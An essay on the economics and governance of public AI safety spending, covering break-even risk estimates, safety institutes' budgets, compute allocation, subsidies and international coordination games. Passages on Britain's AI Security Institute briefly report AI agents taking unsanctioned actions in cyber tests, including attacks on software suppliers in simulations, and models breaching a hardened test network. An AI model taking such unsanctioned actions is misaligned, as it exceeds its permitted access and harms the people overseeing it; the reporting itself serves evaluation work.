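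In consistent units, a 1% risk justifies no spending at the baseline level of effectiveness, and most of the original simulations would give zero spending. Jones's conclusion that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios therefore holds only if the risk is higher or the spending is more effective. A 5% risk, the lower of the median answers in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, would justify spending 8.3% of GDP if that spending could halve the risk.

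The baseline is also pessimistic about small programmes. It assumes that halving the removable risk would take a full year of American GDP, or about $31 trillion. At that rate, the first $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 9 million, short of the 1 in 3.4 million needed to break even. But governments have spent so little that some cheap and useful work probably remains undone. If the first few billion dollars were three times as effective as the baseline implies, they would roughly break even. In slides from August 2025, Jones said that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, was straightforward to justify. Ten years of that spending would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to break even.

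Nobody can measure a reduction that small, or even the risk itself. A survey of researchers records their opinions, and there are no past human extinctions to check them against. Andrew Leigh, in a lecture on human extinction published by the Australian Treasury, accepts that this makes expected values hard to use, but argues that without cost–benefit analysis governments would have no disciplined way to consider the size of the loss. That is reasonable, but a low break-even point is also easy to abuse. Supporters of almost any project can claim that it reduces the risk by 1 in 3.4 million, and so can supporters of projects against pandemics or asteroids, which compete for the same money. Funders would do better to support work with results they can check, such as better security.

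### What governments spend now

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer, reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute. The package also included £165 million for defences against biological threats, £60 million for AI-assisted cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

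The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose 2027 budget plan would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million. Not all of this would go to safety, because under the plan the centre would also promote American "technological and marketplace dominance". In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress has not settled the 2027 budget, and the current stopgap funding expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

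Other public funders have made modest commitments. In 2024, Canada promised its safety institute C$50 million over five years. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for research on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation and the charity Open Philanthropy announced a $20 million safety programme. An international fund for alignment research has more than £15 million from backers that include Canada's institute, according to the UK government. Open Philanthropy also offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 2025.

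Governments spend far more on making AI more capable or more widely used than on making it safe. Highways Magazine reports that Britain allocated £2 billion to AI for the four years from 2026–27, partly to expand public computing power for research 20-fold. The AI Security Institute's share was £240 million, according to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*. The United States has pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Safety spending overlaps a little with this other spending, since the AI Security Institute has priority access to public computers.

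Even if all the new British money arrived in a single year, the safety budgets above would total less than $1 billion. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) argues in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that safety needs over a thousand times its current funding, but that claim relies on Jones's range of 1% to 8% of GDP, so it has the same mismatch in units. The corrected figure of $56 billion is still more than 50 times what these governments and charities spend. Developers' own safety work adds to the total, though much of it serves their customers.

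### Whether money is the constraint

A government could not usefully spend $56 billion on safety research next year. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing power and support (an invented figure), the money would pay for 56,000 researchers. Olson's count, described earlier, found about 373 safety staff at four leading developers. A sudden increase would mostly raise the pay of people who already do this work, or move them from companies to government. Training new researchers takes years, so a budget that grows steadily would achieve more than a single large one. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power may become a tighter limit than the number of researchers.

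Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines where a developer could get more computing power for safety. As in Gan's model of the race, the developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. If it takes the extra power from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it takes it from capability research, new capabilities arrive later, which allows more time for safety research but prolongs the danger at each level of capability.

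Gan limits customers' loss to 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth. If customers lose the full 11.5% at a constant rate, safety's share of computing power rises to 14.8% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Doing most of the safety work early lowers the chance to 51% for the same loss, because knowledge gained early reduces all of the later danger. The developer then starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Letting the developer cut capability research as well improves the results by less than one percentage point.

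Those reductions depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan again assumes the 75%, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that figure to 40%. The model also assumes strongly diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the original learning needs no dedicated computing power.

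The better source of extra computing power for safety depends on what happens to the power that capability research no longer needs after takeoff. If customers can use most of it, they lose a lot from delay, so it is better to take the extra safety power from customers during takeoff. If the customer share after takeoff is below 63.5%, it is better to slow capability research too. But if capability research already takes more than about 64% of a developer's computing power, trimming it causes little delay and is the better source however much customers could use later.

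Anthropic may be in that position. Its share-offering documents imply that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that any extra safety work there should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below the cutoff.

A government could offer to pay for the extra computing power. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% would cost about $2.2 billion a year, roughly 25 times the British institute's annual budget before the October increase. A large country could afford that, but the developer would also have to give up scarce chips that it could use to stay ahead of its rivals. It would have a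 reason to refuse the payment unless the amount covered that loss too.

Jones's model also leaves out the possibility that safety research makes models more capable. Gan tests how much a regulator loses by fixing the split of computing power before knowing how safety research works. At the 11.5% limit, if safety work has no effect on capability, not knowing how productive it is adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Not knowing whether it also advances capability can add 5.9 points if customers can use all the computing power that capability research frees. When safety work advances capability, customers get new capabilities sooner and lose less, so a regulator that knew about this effect could require more safety work. A public funder would therefore learn more from checking how a project affects capabilities than from forecasting exactly how much safety it will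 produce.

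## What public provision would buy, and how it can fail

How much a government needs to know to promote AI safety depends on the method it uses. To give a grant, it only has to believe that a question is worth studying. To offer a prize, it has to describe the answer in advance, and to tax dangerous work, it has to estimate the danger.

| What the market leaves out | Instrument | What the government has to know |
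|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | Grants | Which people and questions are promising |
| A result that experts can describe but nobody has produced | Prizes and purchase promises | How to recognise success |
| Trustworthy tests of dangerous abilities | Public staff and secure facilities | How to run the tests |
| Experiments that outsiders can't afford | Public computing power | Who should get access |
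| Protection that works whichever model an attacker uses | Direct spending on disease surveillance and secure software | Which weaknesses matter most |

### Grants, prizes and direct spending

Exploratory research suits grants because a funder can't write a contract for a discovery nobody has imagined. The terms of a grant matter as well as its size. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared American biologists with two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity, supports scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Government health grants are shorter and pay for a specific project. The charity's scientists wrote almost twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations as similarly accomplished scientists on government grants, and also had more flops. The charity didn't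 choose scientists at random, so good selection may explain part of the gap.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) takes this kind of risk in its programme on mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on subjects such as category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and formal verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification. A company with a product to ship would be unlikely to pay for the category theory. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) reports that Britain also gave £60 million to AI labs at Oxford and University College London in June, having recognised that it could not match big technology companies' spending.

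Even very productive safety research might not end the race between developers. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, danger rises in proportion to a firm's lead over safety knowledge, and firms may keep racing even if that knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Prizes and purchase promises, like the one for pneumococcal vaccine, need a judge who can recognise success. DARPA, the American defence research agency, could do so in a prize contest it ran between 2023 and 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. DARPA had planted the flaws, so it could count how many the systems caught. In the final they found 77% and repaired 61%, up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. The winning team received $4 million, and the finalists agreed to release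 their systems as free software so that others could use the knowledge.

Disease surveillance and secure software protect people even if an attacker's model came from a careless developer or a foreign one. They are useful even if the AI danger never arrives, because a laboratory that tests sewage for new viruses would also detect a natural epidemic. According to HM Treasury, £100 million of the £165 million that Britain announced for biological defences in October will go to an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect threats, and the rest will go to surveillance and medical countermeasures.

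### Taxes and subsidies for developers

A government could instead leave safety work to developers and change what they pay for safety and danger. The ideal tax would equal the expected harm from each developer's activity. If two developers each spent $10 billion on training, and one created $1 billion of expected harm while the other created $3 billion, they would owe $1 billion and $3 billion. But nobody can measure those amounts reliably. A 20% tax on computing would be easy to collect and would charge each developer $2 billion. It would discourage training in general but, like the flat tax that pays for oil spills, it would not reward either developer for taking more care. With only a few firms, it could also backfire in the same way as a cap on computing power.

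To set a subsidy, the government has to know what the developer would have done without it. If a developer already spends $800 million on safety, and a 50% subsidy persuades it to spend $1 billion, the government pays $500 million for $200 million of extra work. Paying only for increases would be cheaper, but it would reward developers for relabelling other work as safety. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese tax cut for companies with high research spending. They estimated that relabelled expenses made up 24% of the research spending that companies reported. Safety work is harder to define than research, so relabelling would probably be a bigger problem.

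The effect of a subsidy also depends on who gets it. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager modelled this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). They found that subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors usually reduces the risk of disaster, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it. A government would therefore have to know how much more careful its chosen developer was, which is very hard to establish from outside.

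A tax on extreme profits needs much less information, since tax authorities already measure profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a voluntary version, in which developers promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits. In its model, a firm's average payoff before it knows how capable it is compared with its rivals is:

Payoff = S/n + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − e) × S

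Here S is the chance that no disaster happens, n is the number of firms and e is enmity, or how much a firm minds a rival's victory. With three firms and enmity at 1, the payoff is S/3. If sharing profits lowered enmity to 0.5, the payoff would be 2S/3, so each extra percentage point of safety would be worth twice as much to the firm. A tax could have the same effect if it made losing the race less bad for a firm, and it would shrink the prize that drives much of the race in Gan's model. But a treasury that expected a large share of the winnings would also have a reason to want them soon.

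### What Britain's institute can test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and that non-profits around the world use its testing tools.

A recent test by AISI illustrates what a public laboratory can do. AISI consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and built a series of simulated company networks, the hardest of which it called Zero Energy. It had strong security controls, and AISI deliberately planted no way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

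AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore measures the models' underlying ability better than it measures the danger from the versions customers use. Few private testers could have run the test, because it required a developer's permission to use a model without safeguards and advice from people who track real attackers.

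*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected the network to hold out "for a lot longer". A public tester therefore needs a steady budget for new tests, since a one-off grant for a benchmark may buy only a few months of useful results. It also needs secure buildings and computers. AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its routine cyber tests, and in October it described security improvements and the work that remained.

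AISI also funds outside researchers. Its Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million along with cloud computing, and its backers include Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. The project can pay for work on problems that no single developer has reason to solve, and it can fund people who would not move to London or join a government.

The institute's main weakness is its lack of legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it cannot compel a company to share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill and has a reason to avoid offending them. It has still published unflattering results, including a September finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and the European Commission can fine a developer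 up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for refusing.

### An American centre without a permanent director

The American equivalent became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this year. It has always depended mainly on voluntary agreements with developers, and it has had trouble keeping leaders. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has run the center on an acting basis since.

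ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the administration also planned to move three senior officials there.

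Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but nobody outside the government can tell without published results. The bill to establish the centre in law would make it harder to abolish. To protect its independence, Congress would also have to give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results, except for details that would help attackers.

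### Computing power for outside researchers

Public computing power could let university researchers repeat companies' experiments and study questions that companies avoid. The US National Science Foundation launched a centre in September to widen access to such computing power, according to Kelley's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). Companies also offer some help. For example, Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One suggested topic is how to improve a model's defensive cyber skills without improving its offensive ones. This work is useful, but the credits run only on the company's own service, and the company chooses who gets them.

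Europe has the most expensive plans. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November that Europe plans seven large computing centres, or "gigafactories", for about €30 billion. They are mainly meant to make Europe more competitive and less dependent on foreign technology, and the Commission has announced no share for safety research. A 5% share would be worth €1.5 billion, about 20 times AISI's annual budget. The Commission could negotiate one most easily now, before private investors commit their money and expect to sell all the capacity. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) puts security programmes at two-thirds of the itemised spending in Britain's October package, though "security" there includes ordinary cyber defence.

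Chips alone don't give researchers access to the most capable models, because companies keep the weights secret. To study how a frontier model behaves, researchers need the developer's permission or a government that can require the developer to grant access. Public computing power is therefore best suited to basic research and work on open models, while studies of frontier models need a secure facility where approved outsiders can work alongside public staff.

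### A public AI developer

A government could also build advanced AI itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare "in some environments". According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer route to advanced AI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

Suppose, with invented figures, that several companies are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 60% whichever of them wins. A public project joins, with a 20% chance of winning and only a 10% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The overall risk falls to 50%. If the companies respond by taking more care and their risk drops to 50%, the overall risk falls to 42%. But if the public project races like everyone else, and the extra competitor pushes everyone's risk up to 65%, the government will have spent billions and increased the overall risk.

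Keeping the project cautious would be hard. Tan's *The Suicide Region* points out that the United States and China are both speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that misaligned AI could cause a global catastrophe. The Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, yet the project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. A safety board with its own staff and the legal power to stop a training run would help, especially if the government could not dismiss its members for using that power.

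Rivals also have to respond by slowing down. A company may feel less pressure to hurry if a careful competitor might win, since losing to that competitor would be less dangerous. It might equally see the competitor's caution as a chance to get ahead. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect companies to slow down when a competitor convincingly commits to doing the same. If they are right, a binding commitment by an existing developer could bring much of the benefit of public provision without adding another competitor for scarce chips and researchers.

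The Harris article describes Switzerland as pursuing a similar approach. The best-known Swiss project is Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion weights, which the team published along with its training data and methods. Researchers can therefore trace the model's behaviour back to its training data, which no leading company allows. But Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, so it is better understood as a research tool than as a cautious competitor. In the example above, a public project with a 1% chance of winning would reduce the overall risk by only half a percentage point.

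Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want something much larger. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, funded by 25 member countries. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a similar European laboratory to develop trustworthy AI, at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. That averages about €10 billion to €12 billion a year, well below the $22 billion a year implied by Anthropic's spending on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Von der Leyen has also compared the gigafactories to CERN, so one cannot tell from the label whether a project is meant to make AI safer or to speed up its development.

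An advanced AI laboratory would also need more secrecy than CERN, whose members can publish their results because particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value. Publishing everything would help attackers and give racing companies the laboratory's best methods, but keeping everything secret would lose much of the public benefit and concentrate power in whoever controlled the laboratory. A more modest joint laboratory that tested models and studied alignment, without trying to build the most capable system, would avoid most of this dilemma but have less influence on the race.

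### How public bodies go wrong

Capture can affect public bodies that fund research as well as those that regulate. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic this year and intended to keep his public post. The committee chair Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford step aside from particular decisions.

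Donations can create a less obvious kind of dependence. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes support worth up to £300 million, of which up to £200 million is model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could therefore supply twice as much as the government. The credits may be a good bargain, since they cost the companies much less than their list price. But a laboratory that builds all its tools on two companies' models will find it awkward to criticise those companies. Buying access at a published price, keeping a second supplier ready, and making senior officials wait before joining a company they have overseen or funded would all reduce the problem.

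Low pay makes capture more likely, because officials who expect to move to a developer have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The general US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, a fraction of what leading developers pay experienced researchers. AISI has recruited well despite paying less, so interesting work and early access to models can make up for some of the gap. Governments can also narrow the gap with special pay scales for technical staff.

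Hiring those people can also push up their pay. Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that much of the extra public money for American research went into higher salaries. He calculated that estimates which ignored this overstated the benefits by 30% to 50%. Because companies had to pay more for the same researchers, public spending crowded out some private research.

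However, *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, found the opposite effect. A 10% increase in government-funded research led companies in the same industry to increase their own by about 5%. Because AI safety has few experienced specialists, crowding out is probably the bigger danger at first. Governments can also crowd out their own work. Kovac reports that overall federal funding for American science is set to fall in 2027, even as the government spends more on AI for research.

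A change of government can undo years of preparation. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Britain announced a supercomputer for Edinburgh in 2023, shelved it after the 2024 election and revived it in 2025. Laws are harder to reverse than executive orders, and an endowment is harder to cut than an annual budget, but both also make it harder to end a failed programme.

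Military priorities can distort public research in ways that are harder to notice. A defence ministry may pay for AI that resists foreign hackers but care less about whether the same AI obeys the law at home. It also has good reasons to keep its results secret, and secret safety research protects far fewer people than published research. DARPA's competition shows that a military agency can publish useful results if the rules require it from the start.

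### Too much regulation and too little preparation

The United States suffered from both harmful regulation and public neglect in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. In early February 2020, after the government declared an emergency, laboratories needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use coronavirus tests they had developed. The FDA had authorised only the test designed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and many of the kits the CDC sent out were faulty. University laboratories with working tests had to wait while the virus spread. By 26 February the CDC had tested only 445 people, not counting those evacuated from abroad. South Korea had quickly authorised a private company's test and by then had tested tens of thousands.

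The FDA relaxed the requirement on 29 February. The requirement had a sensible purpose, since a bad test can miss infections, but within weeks the delay had become more dangerous than bad tests. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by blocking a model that defenders urgently needed to repair software. Approving several independent testers would prevent one laboratory's failure from stopping everyone. The regulator could also set a deadline for each decision and have a named official publicly explain any delay. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would be reasonable for a minor product but reckless for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

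The mask shortage had developed over a decade. During the 2009 flu pandemic, the national stockpile released about 85 million N95 masks, which filter out most airborne particles, and successive governments never fully replaced them. In March 2020 officials estimated that the stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that a severe pandemic would require. Replacing the 85 million at about $1 each would have cost less than $100 million, but politicians had little to gain from restocking. Automatic funding to replace whatever the government uses would have helped, as would an independent body that tested the country's readiness every year and published the results. The same arrangements would suit disease surveillance or a team that responds to stolen AI models.

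Other rules fail because they outlast their reason. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The rule limited speed instead of noise, which gave manufacturers little reason to develop quieter aircraft, and President Trump ordered its repeal only in 2025. Limits on computing power could also become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. The Commission can update the threshold without a new law.

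Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider old rules, but they can end useful ones by accident. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. For AI, legislators could put expiry dates on restrictions but fund testing and surveillance permanently, so that a missed vote would not leave the government unable to detect dangers. But a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe should stay in force until legislators vote on it, even if they vote late.

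## What international coordination would have to supply

Even a government that avoided all these mistakes could not protect its citizens from AI that another country developed carelessly. At home, it can tax people to pay for a public good and punish companies that break its rules. There is no world government to do the same to countries, so each country has to agree to contribute and may prefer to free-ride. This problem is much harder to overcome for some goods than for others.

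### How countries' contributions combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that contributions to a public good don't always add up. Scott Barrett applied the idea to international agreements in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Take three countries that spend $10 billion, $6 billion and $2 billion on some kind of protection:

- If the total counts, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions, everyone gets $18 billion worth of protection.
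- If the best effort counts, as with deflecting an asteroid, everyone gets $10 billion worth, and the other two countries' spending adds nothing.
- If the weakest effort counts, as with eradicating a disease, everyone gets $2 billion worth, because the disease survives in the country that does least.

Suppose that spending another $1 billion on protection would be worth $800 million to the biggest spender, $500 million to the next and $200 million to the smallest. Together they would gain $1.5 billion, but none would pay the whole cost alone. If protection depends on the total effort, any of the three could provide the extra $1 billion, so each has a reason to wait for the others. If it depends on the best effort, the other two need to offer the biggest spender only a little over $200 million. If it depends on the weakest effort, the two larger spenders have to cover at least $800 million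 of the smallest spender's costs, which leaves them up to $500 million better off.

Barrett also describes goods that depend on countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons, and goods that only require everyone to follow the same standard, such as the measurement of time. Mutual restraint needs no cost-sharing but is hard to enforce. A common standard needs little enforcement once enough countries use it. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-term effects of AI, reproduces this classification and applies parts of it to AI. Extending it to the goods in earlier sections gives:

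| Good | How contributions combine | What an agreement has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for safety research | The total counts | Cost-sharing |
| A working alignment method | The best effort counts, once others adopt it | Rules for sharing it |
| Protection of dangerous models from theft | The weakest effort counts | Minimum standards, and help for countries that can't meet them |
| A safe pace of development | Every capable country has to hold back | Common limits, verification, and a cost to staying out |
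| Testing methods and incident reports | Countries gain by using the same ones | A common standard |

An alignment method comes closest to asteroid defence, because one successful effort could be enough to produce it. AI Impacts expected governments to make a substantial attempt at this if they were not racing. But the method would protect people only if every developer of dangerous AI used it. Some might refuse if it made their models slower or more expensive, so protection would still depend on the developer that did the least.

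Restraint gets harder as more countries become able to build frontier AI. If each country independently has a 95% chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all of them do is 86% with three countries and only 60% with ten. This is a reason to negotiate while few countries have that ability.

### Sharing safety research with rivals

The 2025 paper on AI safety as a global public good had co-authors from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. In it, Blomquist and colleagues identify three tensions that an agreement would have to manage.

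The most technical problem is that safety research overlaps with capability research. Countries can share tests for harmful output, plans for handling incidents and designs for shutdown mechanisms without revealing much. Alignment research and methods for making models more reliable are harder to separate from capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries and selective disclosure. For example, a neutral laboratory could run one country's test on another country's model and report only the result.

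Calling AI safety a shared responsibility could also let the few companies and countries that create most of the danger avoid blame. The paper therefore suggests that building on national and regional rules, as aviation and nuclear safety did, has merit. This keeps responsibility clear, but developers may move to countries with lighter rules before international rules are added.

Poorer countries may see safety requirements as a way to keep them from developing. Climate negotiators answered the same objection with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries do more. For AI, this could mean that countries far from the frontier get a say in the rules, and get testing tools and access to models in return for securing their data centres.

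### Smallpox, the ozone layer and nuclear weapons

Smallpox was still infecting more than 10 million people a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication programme in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. The programme cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from international donors, and saves more than $1 billion a year because countries no longer vaccinate against the disease or treat it. Rich countries gained from paying for vaccination elsewhere, as in the weakest-effort example. Countries cooperated despite the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed eradication in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses.

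Health workers fighting smallpox already had a cheap vaccine, and a patient's rash showed them where to use it. No government gained from having smallpox among its own people. AI safety has no comparable remedy yet, and a country might gain a great deal by being the last to stop developing AI. After the eradication campaign, the Soviet Union went on to produce smallpox as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in its biological weapons programme. It had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of inspections.

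The Montreal Protocol of 1987 brought in countries that had more to lose by joining. It limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. Members stopped trading in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and a fund has since given them more than $4 billion to help with the cost. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals.

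The Protocol also had unusually favourable economics. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that it would bring Americans $3.6 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. Manufacturers could sell substitutes for CFCs, but nobody has a safe substitute that does everything frontier AI does.

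Restrictions on advanced chips could serve the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, since only a few companies make the chips. The Montreal measures gave countries a reason to join because they stopped once a country did. The United States currently restricts chip sales to China regardless of how cautious Chinese developers are, so the restrictions give China no reason to accept limits on AI. The leverage may also shrink with time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the American chips it was still allowed to buy while it built its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

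Anyone can check for CFC emissions by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. The ozone layer could tolerate a delay of several years in detecting the increase, but an AI takeoff would be over sooner than that in most of the scenarios that AI researchers worry about.

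The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes about 3,000 inspections and other visits a year at some 1,300 nuclear sites, with a safeguards budget of roughly €150 million. It aims to detect within a month if a country diverts enough separated plutonium for a bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, compared with the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. Inspections are only part of the reason, because American security guarantees also discouraged some allies from building weapons.

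The nuclear non-proliferation regime has also failed at times. Iraq hid a large weapons programme until the 1991 Gulf War, although inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

Advanced chips are roughly to AI what plutonium is to nuclear weapons. Inspectors could count them, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But the same chips can serve customers one day and train a dangerous model the next. A thief can copy a model's weights onto a few drives, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability. It would be even harder for inspectors to establish what a model will do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United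 States could make credible commitments about powerful AI, lists this as an open technical problem.

### Whether countries are in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses this description for the AI race between countries. It measures a country's security as:

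Security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Because the rivalry coefficient, ψ, is positive, safety work always lowers a country's security if it slows the country down, so both countries do as little as they can. This follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for a catastrophe. The justification for leaving it out is that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one.

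*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues instead that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

Both sides can be right, depending on how dangerous governments believe AI to be. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a game between two countries. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, split equally unless one country gets ahead. Advancing costs 0.8, pausing costs 0.2, and a mutual pause still leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 20% when one country advances alone, that country's expected payoff is 80% of 5, minus 0.8, or 3.2. The first row below is Gan's example, and the others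 use the same formulas with different beliefs about the danger.

| Believed chance of catastrophe if one country advances / if both do | Both pause | Advance alone | Both advance | Pause alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Advance whatever the rival does |
| 40% / 50% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Do the same as the rival |
| 20% / 80% | 2.5 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | Do the opposite of the rival |
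| 60% / 80% | 2.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Pause whatever the rival does |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma. The second is a trust dilemma, where reliable information about the rival's behaviour would be enough for countries to cooperate. The third resembles the game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. Countries in the last row don't need an agreement.

With these values, a country stops being tempted to cheat on a mutual pause once it believes that advancing alone carries more than a 34% chance of catastrophe. But the pause holds only if both countries believe this. If one government's beliefs match the first row and its rival's match the last, the less worried government advances while the other pauses. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore change the outcome even if it didn't improve trust.

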